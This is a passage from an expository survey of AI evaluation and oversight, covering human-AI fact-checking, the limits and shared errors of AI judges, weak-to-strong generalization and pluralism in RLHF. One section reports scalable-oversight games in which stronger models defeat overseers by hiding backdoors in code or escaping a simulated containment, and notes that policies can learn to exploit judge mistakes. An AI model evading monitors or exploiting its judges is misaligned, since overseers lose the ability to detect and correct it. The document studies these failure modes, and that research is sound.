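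The method can correct the AI's errors only on sentences where the AI is unsure. The AI rater made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident. People never saw those sentences, so more than half of the errors went uncorrected. Routing therefore depends on the AI being more accurate when it is confident, which was true here but may not be for other tasks. The researchers also picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the benefit may be slightly smaller on new ones.

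### Showing evidence without a verdict

Routing sends people the cases in which the AI is most often wrong, so an AI assistant gives its worst advice on the cases they have to judge. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of assistance, each with a separate group of raters, and compared them with a tenth group that had no assistance. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the ten groups.

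| What the rater saw | All | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Seeing the full report helped people a lot when the AI was right and hurt them a lot when it was wrong, and the overall change was not significant. When people saw only the search results and quotations, they got much of the help without the harm. The AI had done the time-consuming searching, but people still had to draw their own conclusions. The evidence the AI found could still be useful when its verdict was wrong.

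One group of raters saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This one-turn debate avoided over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9%, slightly below that of unassisted people. Raters may have ignored the reports, which contained twice as much text as any other form of assistance. The AI also had not been trained to argue both sides, so this was not a strong test of debate. Offering raters double pay for accurate work did not stop them from relying too much on the AI's verdicts.

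The researchers next collected enough ratings to take majority votes among people who saw the evidence. These votes were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this improvement probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

Results from a later round suggest that practice matters more than it first appeared. By then, the accuracy of raters without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Routing with their majority votes was 90.3% accurate, and adding the evidence raised this only to 90.5%. The full report with the AI's confidence now reduced accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The later results therefore support routing more strongly than assistance. Even with assistance, people who rated every sentence were less accurate than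 the AI rater working alone.

### How much time do people save?

In the fact-checking study, routing cut the number of sentences that people had to read by 85%, from 1,918 to the 280 uncertain ones. Unassisted raters in the first round completed about 25 ratings an hour, so rating all 1,918 sentences once would take about 76 hours. People with the evidence completed about 15 an hour on harder sentences, so rating the 280 once would take about 19 hours, three quarters less time.

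The saving came from routing, since every form of assistance made people slower. Search results alone slowed them the most, possibly because people read them carefully. A developer who used only the AI rater would save the 19 hours but lose two or three percentage points of accuracy.

Critiques mainly made reviews more thorough. A reviewer who only has to confirm a critic's comments could in principle need much less than 50 minutes, but would stop looking for bugs the critic had missed. A debate in Carro and colleagues' format is at most 600 words long and takes about three minutes to read. That saves time if the judge would otherwise have to research the question, as the freelancers did for Recchia and colleagues. The freelancers spent roughly 1,700 hours in total on research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted GPT-4's answers without reading them.

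The researchers could make these comparisons only because they had correct answers from experts. Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become harder to get as AI improves, and people will need more skill to add anything to the AI's judgment. A developer could then struggle to tell whether a person who overrules the AI is right.

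## Can a judge be trusted on a model as capable as itself, or more so?

Developers check an AI judge's reliability by comparing its verdicts with ground-truth labels, such as those from Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. These labels are hardest to get for a new model that is better than its predecessors, so a developer would like to collect only a few, use them to correct the judge's biases, and let the judge label the rest. This can work well if the judge is much better than the model. If the two are about equally good, the developer still needs almost as many ground-truth labels as without the judge, and the judge tends to miss the model's mistakes because it makes many of them itself.

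### How many labels can a judge save?

Suppose a developer measures a new model's accuracy with a judge that marks an answer right only if it matches the judge's own. Each question has two options, and the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly. Model A is right on the same 80% and another 5%, while model B is right on the same 80% and another 10%. The judge marks the extra right answers wrong, and it marks the models' wrong answers right because they match its own. Model A therefore scores 95%, though its true accuracy is 85%, and model B scores 90%, which is its true accuracy. A perfect model would score 80%, the lowest of the three.

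Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on two-option questions if every model gets right every question that the judge gets right. Real models don't fully meet this condition, but the ranking was still badly out of order when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the MMLU exam questions, to grade the ten best models on that test.

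High agreement with experts does little to ensure that a judge ranks the best models correctly, because their scores usually differ by only a few points. Judges on MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, agree with experts about 85% of the time. Such a judge could in principle overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so it is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores are more than 30 points apart.

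A developer can correct the bias by having experts label some of the answers:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labeled answers)

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 100,000 answers. On the 1,000 that experts also labeled, the judge passes 80% and the experts pass 74%. With λ = 1, the estimated pass rate is 74 + (82 − 80) = 76%. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but its precision still depends on the 1,000 expert labels. With λ = 0, the developer ignores the judge and uses the experts' 74%.

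To see how much the judge helps, let s be an answer's true score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and j the judge's score for it. With n expert labels and as many AI verdicts as the developer likes, the variance of the estimate, or its average squared error, is

Var(s − λj) / n

The λ that makes this smallest is Cov(s, j) / Var(j). Putting it into the formula gives

(1 − ρ²) × Var(s) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. Without the judge, the variance would be Var(s) / n. Using the judge is therefore like multiplying the number of expert labels by

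1 / (1 − ρ²)

If the AI's verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 with the labels, using them is as good as having a third more labels. A correlation of 0.7 is as good as having nearly twice as many, and 0.9 about five times as many. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same verdicts and labels. Collecting more AI verdicts wouldn't improve these figures, because the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

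To see how high the correlation can be when the judge is no better than the model, suppose the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge gets 900 of its 1,000 verdicts right. The best case for the developer is that all 100 of the judge's errors are rejections of right answers. The judge then passes 800 answers, all of them right, and rejects 200, of which 100 are right and 100 wrong. The developer can therefore trust every pass, but a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

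A yes-or-no quantity with probability p has a variance of p × (1 − p). Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With the judge, the passed answers add no variance and the rejected fifth adds 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The judge therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8, so about 5,600 expert labels give the same precision as 10,000 without it.

The same reasoning works for any accuracy b above one half. The judge rejects a share 2(1 − b) of the answers, half of them wrongly, which leaves a variance of (1 − b) / 2. Without the judge the variance is b(1 − b), so the gain is

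b(1 − b) ÷ (1 − b)/2 = 2b

Since b can't be more than 1, the gain can't be more than 2. Dorner and colleagues check the other ways the judge's errors could be distributed and find none that gives a gain above 2. They therefore prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

Most judges will save fewer labels than the one in the example. If that judge instead rejected 50 right answers and passed 50 wrong ones, the gain would drop from 1.8 to about 1.25. A judge that passes everything would also agree with the experts 90% of the time, but it would save no labels.

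For the two-hour agent tasks priced earlier, 10,000 labels at $111 an hour would cost $2.2 million. The best possible judge of this kind would cut that to $1.2 million, which is a useful saving, but the developer would still have to find the experts.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for several real judges. On MMLU, this maximum was often well below 2, and it exceeded 2 only when strong judges marked a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the maximum, but it still stayed under 2 when the judge marked a stronger model.

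The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. The limit rises from 2 to 4 if the judge makes half as many errors as the model, and to 20 if it makes a tenth as many. A model that can't write a certain proof may be able to check one, and a judge with that advantage could save a lot of labels. The MMLU experiments could not reveal such an advantage, because each judge answered the questions itself and its answers were used as the answer key.

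The theorem is also about evaluating a model, and it doesn't limit how useful AI labels can be in training. Lee and colleagues found that policies trained with AI labels did about as well as those trained with human labels, which is compatible with the theorem, but they needed human evaluators to find this out. The theorem applies to human labels too, so if crowdworkers are less accurate than the model they evaluate, their labels can at most double the value of the experts' labels.

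### Do judges make the same mistakes as the models they judge?

A judge can only catch an error that it doesn't make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
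|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. On the Helm data, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts about 74%.

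The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of exam questions. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong. The real excess over chance is probably smaller than the table shows. But agreement on tempting wrong options still matters for oversight, because a judge is just as likely to choose them.

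A judge can score a model too high when the two share errors. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and again uses its own answers as the key. A weaker model gets 70 right, including 5 that the judge gets wrong, and both are wrong on 15. The judge accepts the 65 answers that both get right and rejects the model's other 5 right answers. If the two choose the same wrong option on 60% of the 15 questions they both miss, the judge also accepts 9 wrong answers and gives the model 74. At the chance rate of a third, it would accept 5 wrong answers and give the correct score of 70.

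A stronger model might get 90 right, including 12 that the judge gets wrong, while both get another 8 wrong. The judge rejects the 12 correct answers, accepts about 5 of the 8 wrong ones, and gives the model about 83 instead of 90. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

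Earlier studies had found that judges favor their own answers, and some leaderboards try to avoid this by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges also favor other models that resemble them. They measured resemblance with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

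Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 3% (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), so they would agree on 52% by chance. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to every option, not just their top choices.

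Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. On average, the correlation between a judge's scores and the models' similarity to that judge was 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because good models resemble good judges and deserve high scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

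Qwen2.5 72B, acting as judge, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, graded against an answer key, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. Goel and colleagues can't show that similarity causes the higher marks, because they would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good method for that.

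They also compared 130 models and, like Kim and colleagues, found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty explained little of it.

The models in these two studies are from 2025 or earlier, but a test from October 2026 supports the same conclusion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared five judges on 5,003 verdicts, each about whether or how well a text met one criterion of a rubric. Three were inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. Because decision models work so differently from language models, one might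 expect them to make different mistakes.

The language models repeated Jev's most confident wrong verdicts 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Larger models from the same three vendors repeated the errors too.

"Wrong" here means different from the human label, and some of these differences may arise because the judges are stricter. On six of the seven sets of texts with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. The people may have followed conventions that nobody wrote into the rubrics. On HelpSteer2, the set of AI answers that Zhang and colleagues studied, the language models matched the human rating between 39% and 55% of the time. Always predicting the same rating would have matched it 60% of the time. A developer who trained on these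 judges' scores would get a consistent signal, but it would differ from what the human raters wanted.

### Why a panel of judges helps less than its size suggests

Having several judges vote reduces only the errors they don't share. As with annotators, if each of five judges has an independent 20% chance of error, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But suppose 10% of cases fool every judge, and each judge independently gets about 11% of the rest wrong. Each judge's error rate is still 20%, but the majority of five is now wrong about 11% of the time. With 101 judges the figure is 10%, and adding more can't lower it, because the same 10% of cases fool them all.

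For judges whose scores a developer averages, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under 2. If r is 0.2, five are equivalent to 2.8 and a hundred to 4.8. After the first few judges, lowering r therefore helps more than adding judges.

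A panel still removes erratic verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch also cite a 2024 study in which juries of smaller judges from different vendors reduced bias. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that using different vendors lowers r only a little when all the models are good. A developer would therefore need ground-truth labels to measure how often the judges share errors, and without them could easily mistake a unanimous verdict for a correct one.

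Rao and Callison-Burch also tried combining judges in a cascade, where a decision model's verdict stands if its confidence is above a threshold and a language model judges the remaining cases. Even when they chose the threshold with hindsight, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge. The cascade was much cheaper than using a language model for every case, because the language models cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models. But it couldn't correct errors that both stages made.

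People may be better than another model at the second stage of judging, as they were on the sentences where Jain and colleagues' AI rater was unsure. However, people also tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

### Overseeing a model that is stronger than its overseer

The judges so far have dealt with models that were trying to answer well. A judge would face a harder task if a stronger model were actively trying to get past it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, study this case by having language models play games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They rate both sides with the Elo system from chess:

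P(overseer succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − O) / 400))

where O is the overseer's rating and M is the rating of the model it oversees. Equal ratings give 50%. If the model is 200 points ahead, the overseer succeeds 24% of the time, and at 400 points 9%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, in different units, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 points of reward.

Each language model has several ratings. Its general rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. It also has a rating for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues assume that a game rating stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with the general rating, and flattens out again once the model plays as well as anyone can. They fitted these lines to the results of up to 14 models and estimated how often oversight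 would succeed against a model 400 general points above the overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Tell whether a program has a hidden function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI contained in a simulation | 9.4% |

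At this gap, the debate judge gets almost nothing from the debate, because tossing a coin would give 50%. A player acting at random would almost never win the other games, so 51.7% in debate is hardly more reassuring than 10% in one of them.

Debate is encouraging in one respect, because more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were not much better at persuading judges. In Backdoor Code, however, the overseen models' ratings rose faster than the overseers', so oversight there should become harder as both improve.

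### Chains of overseers

If a gap of 400 points is too wide, a developer could try to cross it in smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next. The figures in the table above already assume the best number of steps for each game. Recursive reward modeling has a similar structure, but people stay involved in each round.

Splitting the gap makes every step easier, but all the steps have to succeed. Suppose that one point of general rating is worth one point in the game for both sides, so the lines have a slope of 1. Then the chance that a chain of n steps succeeds is

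[1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400)]^(−n)

Let G, the general gap between the first overseer and the final model, be 400. The domain gap, D, is the final model's rating in the game minus the first overseer's.

With D = 0, the final model is 400 points more capable in general than the first overseer, but the two are evenly matched in the game, so a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Since 400 general points are worth 400 points in the game, an overseer would be 400 points ahead in the game against an equally capable model. In a chain of two steps, each overseer faces a model 200 general points above it, which reduces that lead to 200 points. Each step then succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%, of the time.

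With D = 400, equally capable models are evenly matched, so a model that is 200 points behind in general capability is also 200 points behind in the game. A single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, and both succeed only 6% of the time.

| Steps | Each step (D = 0) | Whole chain (D = 0) | Each step (D = 400) | Whole chain (D = 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
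| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% | 24% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% | 36% | 2% |

A chain therefore helps if overseeing is sufficiently easier than evading, and makes things worse if the two are equally hard. Even in the favorable case, 58% is a poor success rate for a safety measure. If a developer had to get three generations of models through such a chain, and any failure were permanent, the chance of success would be about 20%. Engels and colleagues point out that the United States expects aircraft to have less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours.

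The exact percentages deserve little weight. The tested models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so the result for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation. The models were prompted to play their roles, and the strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that a successful step makes the next overseer completely trustworthy. If one overseer misses a fault that the next model inherits, later steps could be much less likely to succeed than the formula implies, and correlated errors make this more plausible.

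These games are a pessimistic guide to everyday judging, because an ordinary policy in preference training is not trying to escape. But such a policy can still learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, so the games remain relevant. A more capable policy may find more of these mistakes, though Gao and colleagues saw no sign of that in their two small policies.

### Can a strong model learn from a weak supervisor?

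The main reason for optimism is that a model doesn't have to copy its supervisor's mistakes. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained large models on labels from smaller ones and found that the large models were often more accurate than the small ones. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. The small model stands in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves.

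Their explanation is that the strong model already has much of the knowledge it needs from pretraining. The labels mostly show it which task to do, and it can do that task better than the weaker model that produced them. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets sarcastic ones wrong. A large model that already recognizes sarcasm may learn from the many correct labels that the task is to identify the reviewer's opinion, and then classify the sarcastic reviews correctly. If it instead learns that sarcastic praise counts as positive, it will repeat the small model's mistake.

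Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer, openly available models. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students 7 to 9 billion, and the team ran all 12 pairings on 15 language tasks:

1. They trained the weak supervisor on correct labels until it was good at the task.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, with some mistakes.
3. They trained the student on the supervisor's labels.
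4. For comparison, they also trained a copy of the student on correct labels.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student beat its supervisor by 3.3 points. If correct labels are the ceiling, the gap was 7.1 points, so the student closed a little under half of it.

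Goel and colleagues then split the test questions by which models got them right. Where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct labels was right, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time. It can't have got those answers from the supervisor, which supports Burns and colleagues' explanation. But where the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the weakly supervised student was still right 42.2% of the time, apparently because it had learned some things from the supervisor that the other student lacked. A student that got every question right that either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels did would score 89.2%, so the usual ceiling is too low.

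Students also gained more from supervisors that were less like them. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. If capable models keep making more similar mistakes, they will learn less from each other, so the trend that makes AI judges less reliable would also weaken this remedy.

Weak-to-strong generalization is compatible with the label-saving theorem. A student can be more accurate than its supervisor's labels, but the researchers needed correct labels to discover this. If they had scored the student against the supervisor's labels, they would have marked it wrong wherever it avoided the supervisor's mistakes, just as a judge penalizes models that are more accurate than it is.

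The experiments may also be easier for the student than real use would be. They use established language tests that people can do, and the student may have seen many similar examples in pretraining. On a task that nobody can do yet, the student may have less relevant knowledge for the labels to bring out. The student also learned from a fixed set of labels, whereas in reinforcement learning it would keep producing new answers for the supervisor to score and could learn to exploit the supervisor's weaknesses.

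Finally, these tasks have correct answers, so a student that departs from its labels can be right, but many preference comparisons have no correct answer. If a supervisor's labels favor short answers because they reflect the views of people who prefer them, a student that favors long answers has replaced those people's preference with a different one, not corrected a mistake. An accuracy test can't determine which preference the model should follow.

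## What does it mean to preserve pluralism, and do human annotator pools do it?

When people prefer different answers because they want different things, preserving pluralism means training a model to represent those differences instead of only the most popular or average answer. RLHF with human annotators does this badly. The early annotator pools whose make-up is public were small and unrepresentative, and ordinary RLHF can lose most of a minority's view even if the pool represents everyone perfectly. Both problems predate AI judges, so they are the baseline for comparing AI judges with human annotators.

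### Three kinds of pluralism

In *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose someone asks a model whether their country should lower the voting age to 16.

A model with Overton pluralism gives all the reasonable answers. It might write that some people support the change because many 16-year-olds work and pay tax, that others oppose it because 16-year-olds have little experience of adult life, and that a third group would try it in local elections first. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.

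With steerable pluralism, the model answers from whatever perspective the user requests. It argues for the change when asked for a youth campaigner's view, and against it when asked for the view of someone who thinks voting should come with full adult responsibilities.

With distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If 35% of a country's adults support the change, 55% oppose it and 10% are unsure, the model gives those answers in the same proportions over many conversations, though each user sees only one answer.

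A single model may not be able to be pluralistic in all three ways. For example, a model that lists every view in every reply isn't distributionally pluralistic, because few people answer a survey that way. Overton pluralism suits giving advice, steerable pluralism suits helping with writing, and distributional pluralism suits simulating surveys for research.

Each kind of pluralism also requires somebody to decide what to include. For Overton pluralism, they must decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include answers supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence and answers that a significant part of the population accepts. For steerable pluralism, they must decide which perspectives to allow, and broad labels such as "conservative" can turn into stereotypes. For distributional pluralism, they must choose a target population, and a chatbot with users all over the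 world has no obvious one.

### When should a model give one answer?

Sorensen and colleagues give several reasons for pluralism. People with different values use the same models and want to adapt them. Training towards an average treats disagreement as noise, although the disagreement contains information about what people want. Seeing several views may help people think a question through, and many societies value accepting competing views for its own sake.

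These reasons don't apply to questions with verifiable answers. A model that gave wrong answers about the current voting age as often as people believe them would help nobody. An Overton-pluralistic model can also create false balance by presenting a discredited claim beside a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues therefore treat an answer as correct, rather than just reasonable, if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. Agreement is the weaker test because overwhelming majorities are sometimes wrong.

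Safety is another reason for a single standard. A distributionally pluralistic model would repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Averaging over conflicting standards can also be unsafe, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, then tested them on pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, and the one trained on both sets preferred it in 25.1%. But the harmlessness model was only 49.5% accurate at judging helpfulness, about the same as chance. A developer therefore needs both standards, and also needs to decide when harmlessness takes priority, because pooling the comparisons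 doesn't determine that.

Sometimes people disagree about values but still need one decision. Xu, Santosh and Plank's *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* ("Selbstzweck" is German for "an end in itself") points to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and record the dissenting opinions. An AI system could likewise give one verdict and report the disagreement behind it. The paper also separates legitimate disagreement from mistakes such as misreading the instructions, which nobody needs to preserve. Zhang and colleagues' findings suggest that such mistakes cause only a minority of disagreements.

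Ordinary users seem to make a similar distinction between facts and values. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people what they wanted from a language model. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 on average, and most gave similar ratings. They rated the importance of alignment with values 54 on average, but their ratings varied widely.

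### How RLHF can erase a minority

Suppose that an annotator pool represents a model's users exactly. One group makes up 60% of it and prefers answer A to answer B nine times in ten. The other 40% prefer A only one time in ten. The share of all comparisons that A wins is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score should exceed B's by log(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. The reward model learns only this gap, not the two groups' separate preferences.

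The policy then trains on the usual objective, expected reward minus β times divergence from the starting model. Let p be the probability that the policy gives A, and suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often. A small increase in p adds reward at a rate of 0.32 and adds to the penalty at a rate of β × log(p / (1 − p)). The best p is where the two rates are equal:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 0.32 / β

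With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.2, so the odds of A are about 25 to 1. The policy therefore gives A about 96% of the time and B only about 4%, even though 40% of the annotators usually chose B.

For any starting model, the rule is

final odds of A = starting odds of A × (0.58 / 0.42)^(1/β)

If the policy starts out equally likely to give A or B and β = 1, it ends up giving A 58% of the time, the same as in the pooled comparisons. Any smaller β exaggerates the majority's lead. The table shows how often the policy gives A from the same start, for the 58–42 split and for a nearly even one.

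| β | A wins 58% of comparisons | A wins 51% of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 60% |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 88% |

OpenAI used 0.02 for InstructGPT. The table shows the best possible result under the objective, but real training may stop well before reaching it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that stopping early reduces this bias but can't remove it, because the objective itself is biased. In the extreme case, which they call "preference collapse", the policy practically ignores the minority. This can happen even if the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty, the policy always gives the answer with the highest score, even if only 51% of people prefer it.

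The result also depends on how often the starting model gives each answer. If it gives A only 1% of the time, then with β = 0.1 the trained policy gives A about 20% of the time, even though A wins most comparisons. The minority's answer dominates only because the starting model already favored it.

Whether 96% is a bad result depends on the developer's aim. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, always giving A satisfies the most people, since users would prefer it 58% of the time. A distributionally pluralistic model that gave A 58% of the time and B 42% would match users' preferences only about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). A steerable model that gave each group its usual choice would match them 90% of the time.

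Steering is therefore much better when people want different things for themselves, such as short or long answers. Matching the population makes more sense when the spread of answers itself matters, as in a simulated survey. Ordinary RLHF does neither by default. Several methods are designed to keep disagreement, and Xiao and colleagues propose one that uses a different penalty to make the policy match the reward model's proportions.

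### RLHF as a voting rule

With only two answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that wins more comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with three or more, preference training ranks the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, even though nobody chose that rule.

In a Borda count with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Suppose 100 annotators have these preferences:

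- 60 annotators prefer A to B, and B to C.
- 40 annotators prefer B to C, and C to A.

A gets 120 points (60 × 2), B gets 140 (60 × 1 + 40 × 2) and C gets 40. B wins, although 60% of annotators like A best and A would beat B in a direct vote.

The comparisons lead to the same ranking. A wins 60% of its comparisons against B and 60% against C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, and its average of 70% is the highest score. In this case the rule favors a compromise that nobody ranks last, which is better for the minority than the result of a simple majority vote.

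But the outcome depends on which answers the annotators see. Without C, A beats B 60 to 40. Including C changes the winner, even though C loses to both A and B. Since models write most of the candidate responses, a losing answer can affect what the next model learns.

A Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 annotators who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, A still gets 120 points, but C gets 100 and B only 80, so A now wins. One annotator would rarely have much effect, but a large group with a shared interest could.

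The comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 50 points. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points, but in comparisons 80% of users would prefer the response that leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Giving more weight to strong preferences would help the low-income students, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

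The Borda result assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to come up, and that the reward model can assign any score to any answer. Real training only approximates these conditions. In a small simulation, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

### Who are the annotators?

So far the annotators have represented the users exactly. *Decoding Alignment* collects what OpenAI and Anthropic published about two early pools that did not.

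| | OpenAI, for InstructGPT | Anthropic, for its first assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 53% Southeast Asia, 17% United States | All in the United States |
| Age | 75% under 35 | About 80% aged 45 or younger |
| Education | 90% with an undergraduate or master's degree | Over 70% with one |
| Gender | Roughly equal numbers of men and women | Roughly equal numbers of men and women |

Both pools were younger and better educated than the general public, and Anthropic's was also 68% White. OpenAI had only about 40 contractors, and averages over so few people depend heavily on who is included.

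The two companies also selected annotators differently. OpenAI's screening for agreement with its researchers made the labels more consistent, but it may also have excluded people with different values. Anthropic didn't filter workers by agreement and mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to get more diverse data. At first, though, it recruited from the most prolific workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

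Companies have disclosed much less since then. The survey covers six model families from five companies, up to 2025, and finds detailed information on this kind of training only for early models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors add nothing about who the annotators were. Meta described how it tested candidates for Llama 2, including whether they agreed with its guidelines on sensitive topics, but not how many it hired or where they came from. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say in general terms that data-work companies recruit and manage the workers.

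The early annotator pools are a poor guide to today's, which can include thousands of contractors and many specialists. Today's pools may well be more diverse, but outsiders can't check this, and a large pool of doctors and lawyers could be less representative than a small pool of ordinary users.

Academic researchers report more, but they often leave out the details that matter for pluralism. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on natural language processing published between 2018 and 2025. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details, after finding that it matched their own final labels about as well as two human readers matched each other.

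For 90.4% of tasks, the papers explained how annotators were recruited, and for 86.5% they described the annotators' expertise. They reported language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. Demographic details were also scarce. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where an annotator's background matters most, gave them somewhat more often, but their reporting was no better overall.

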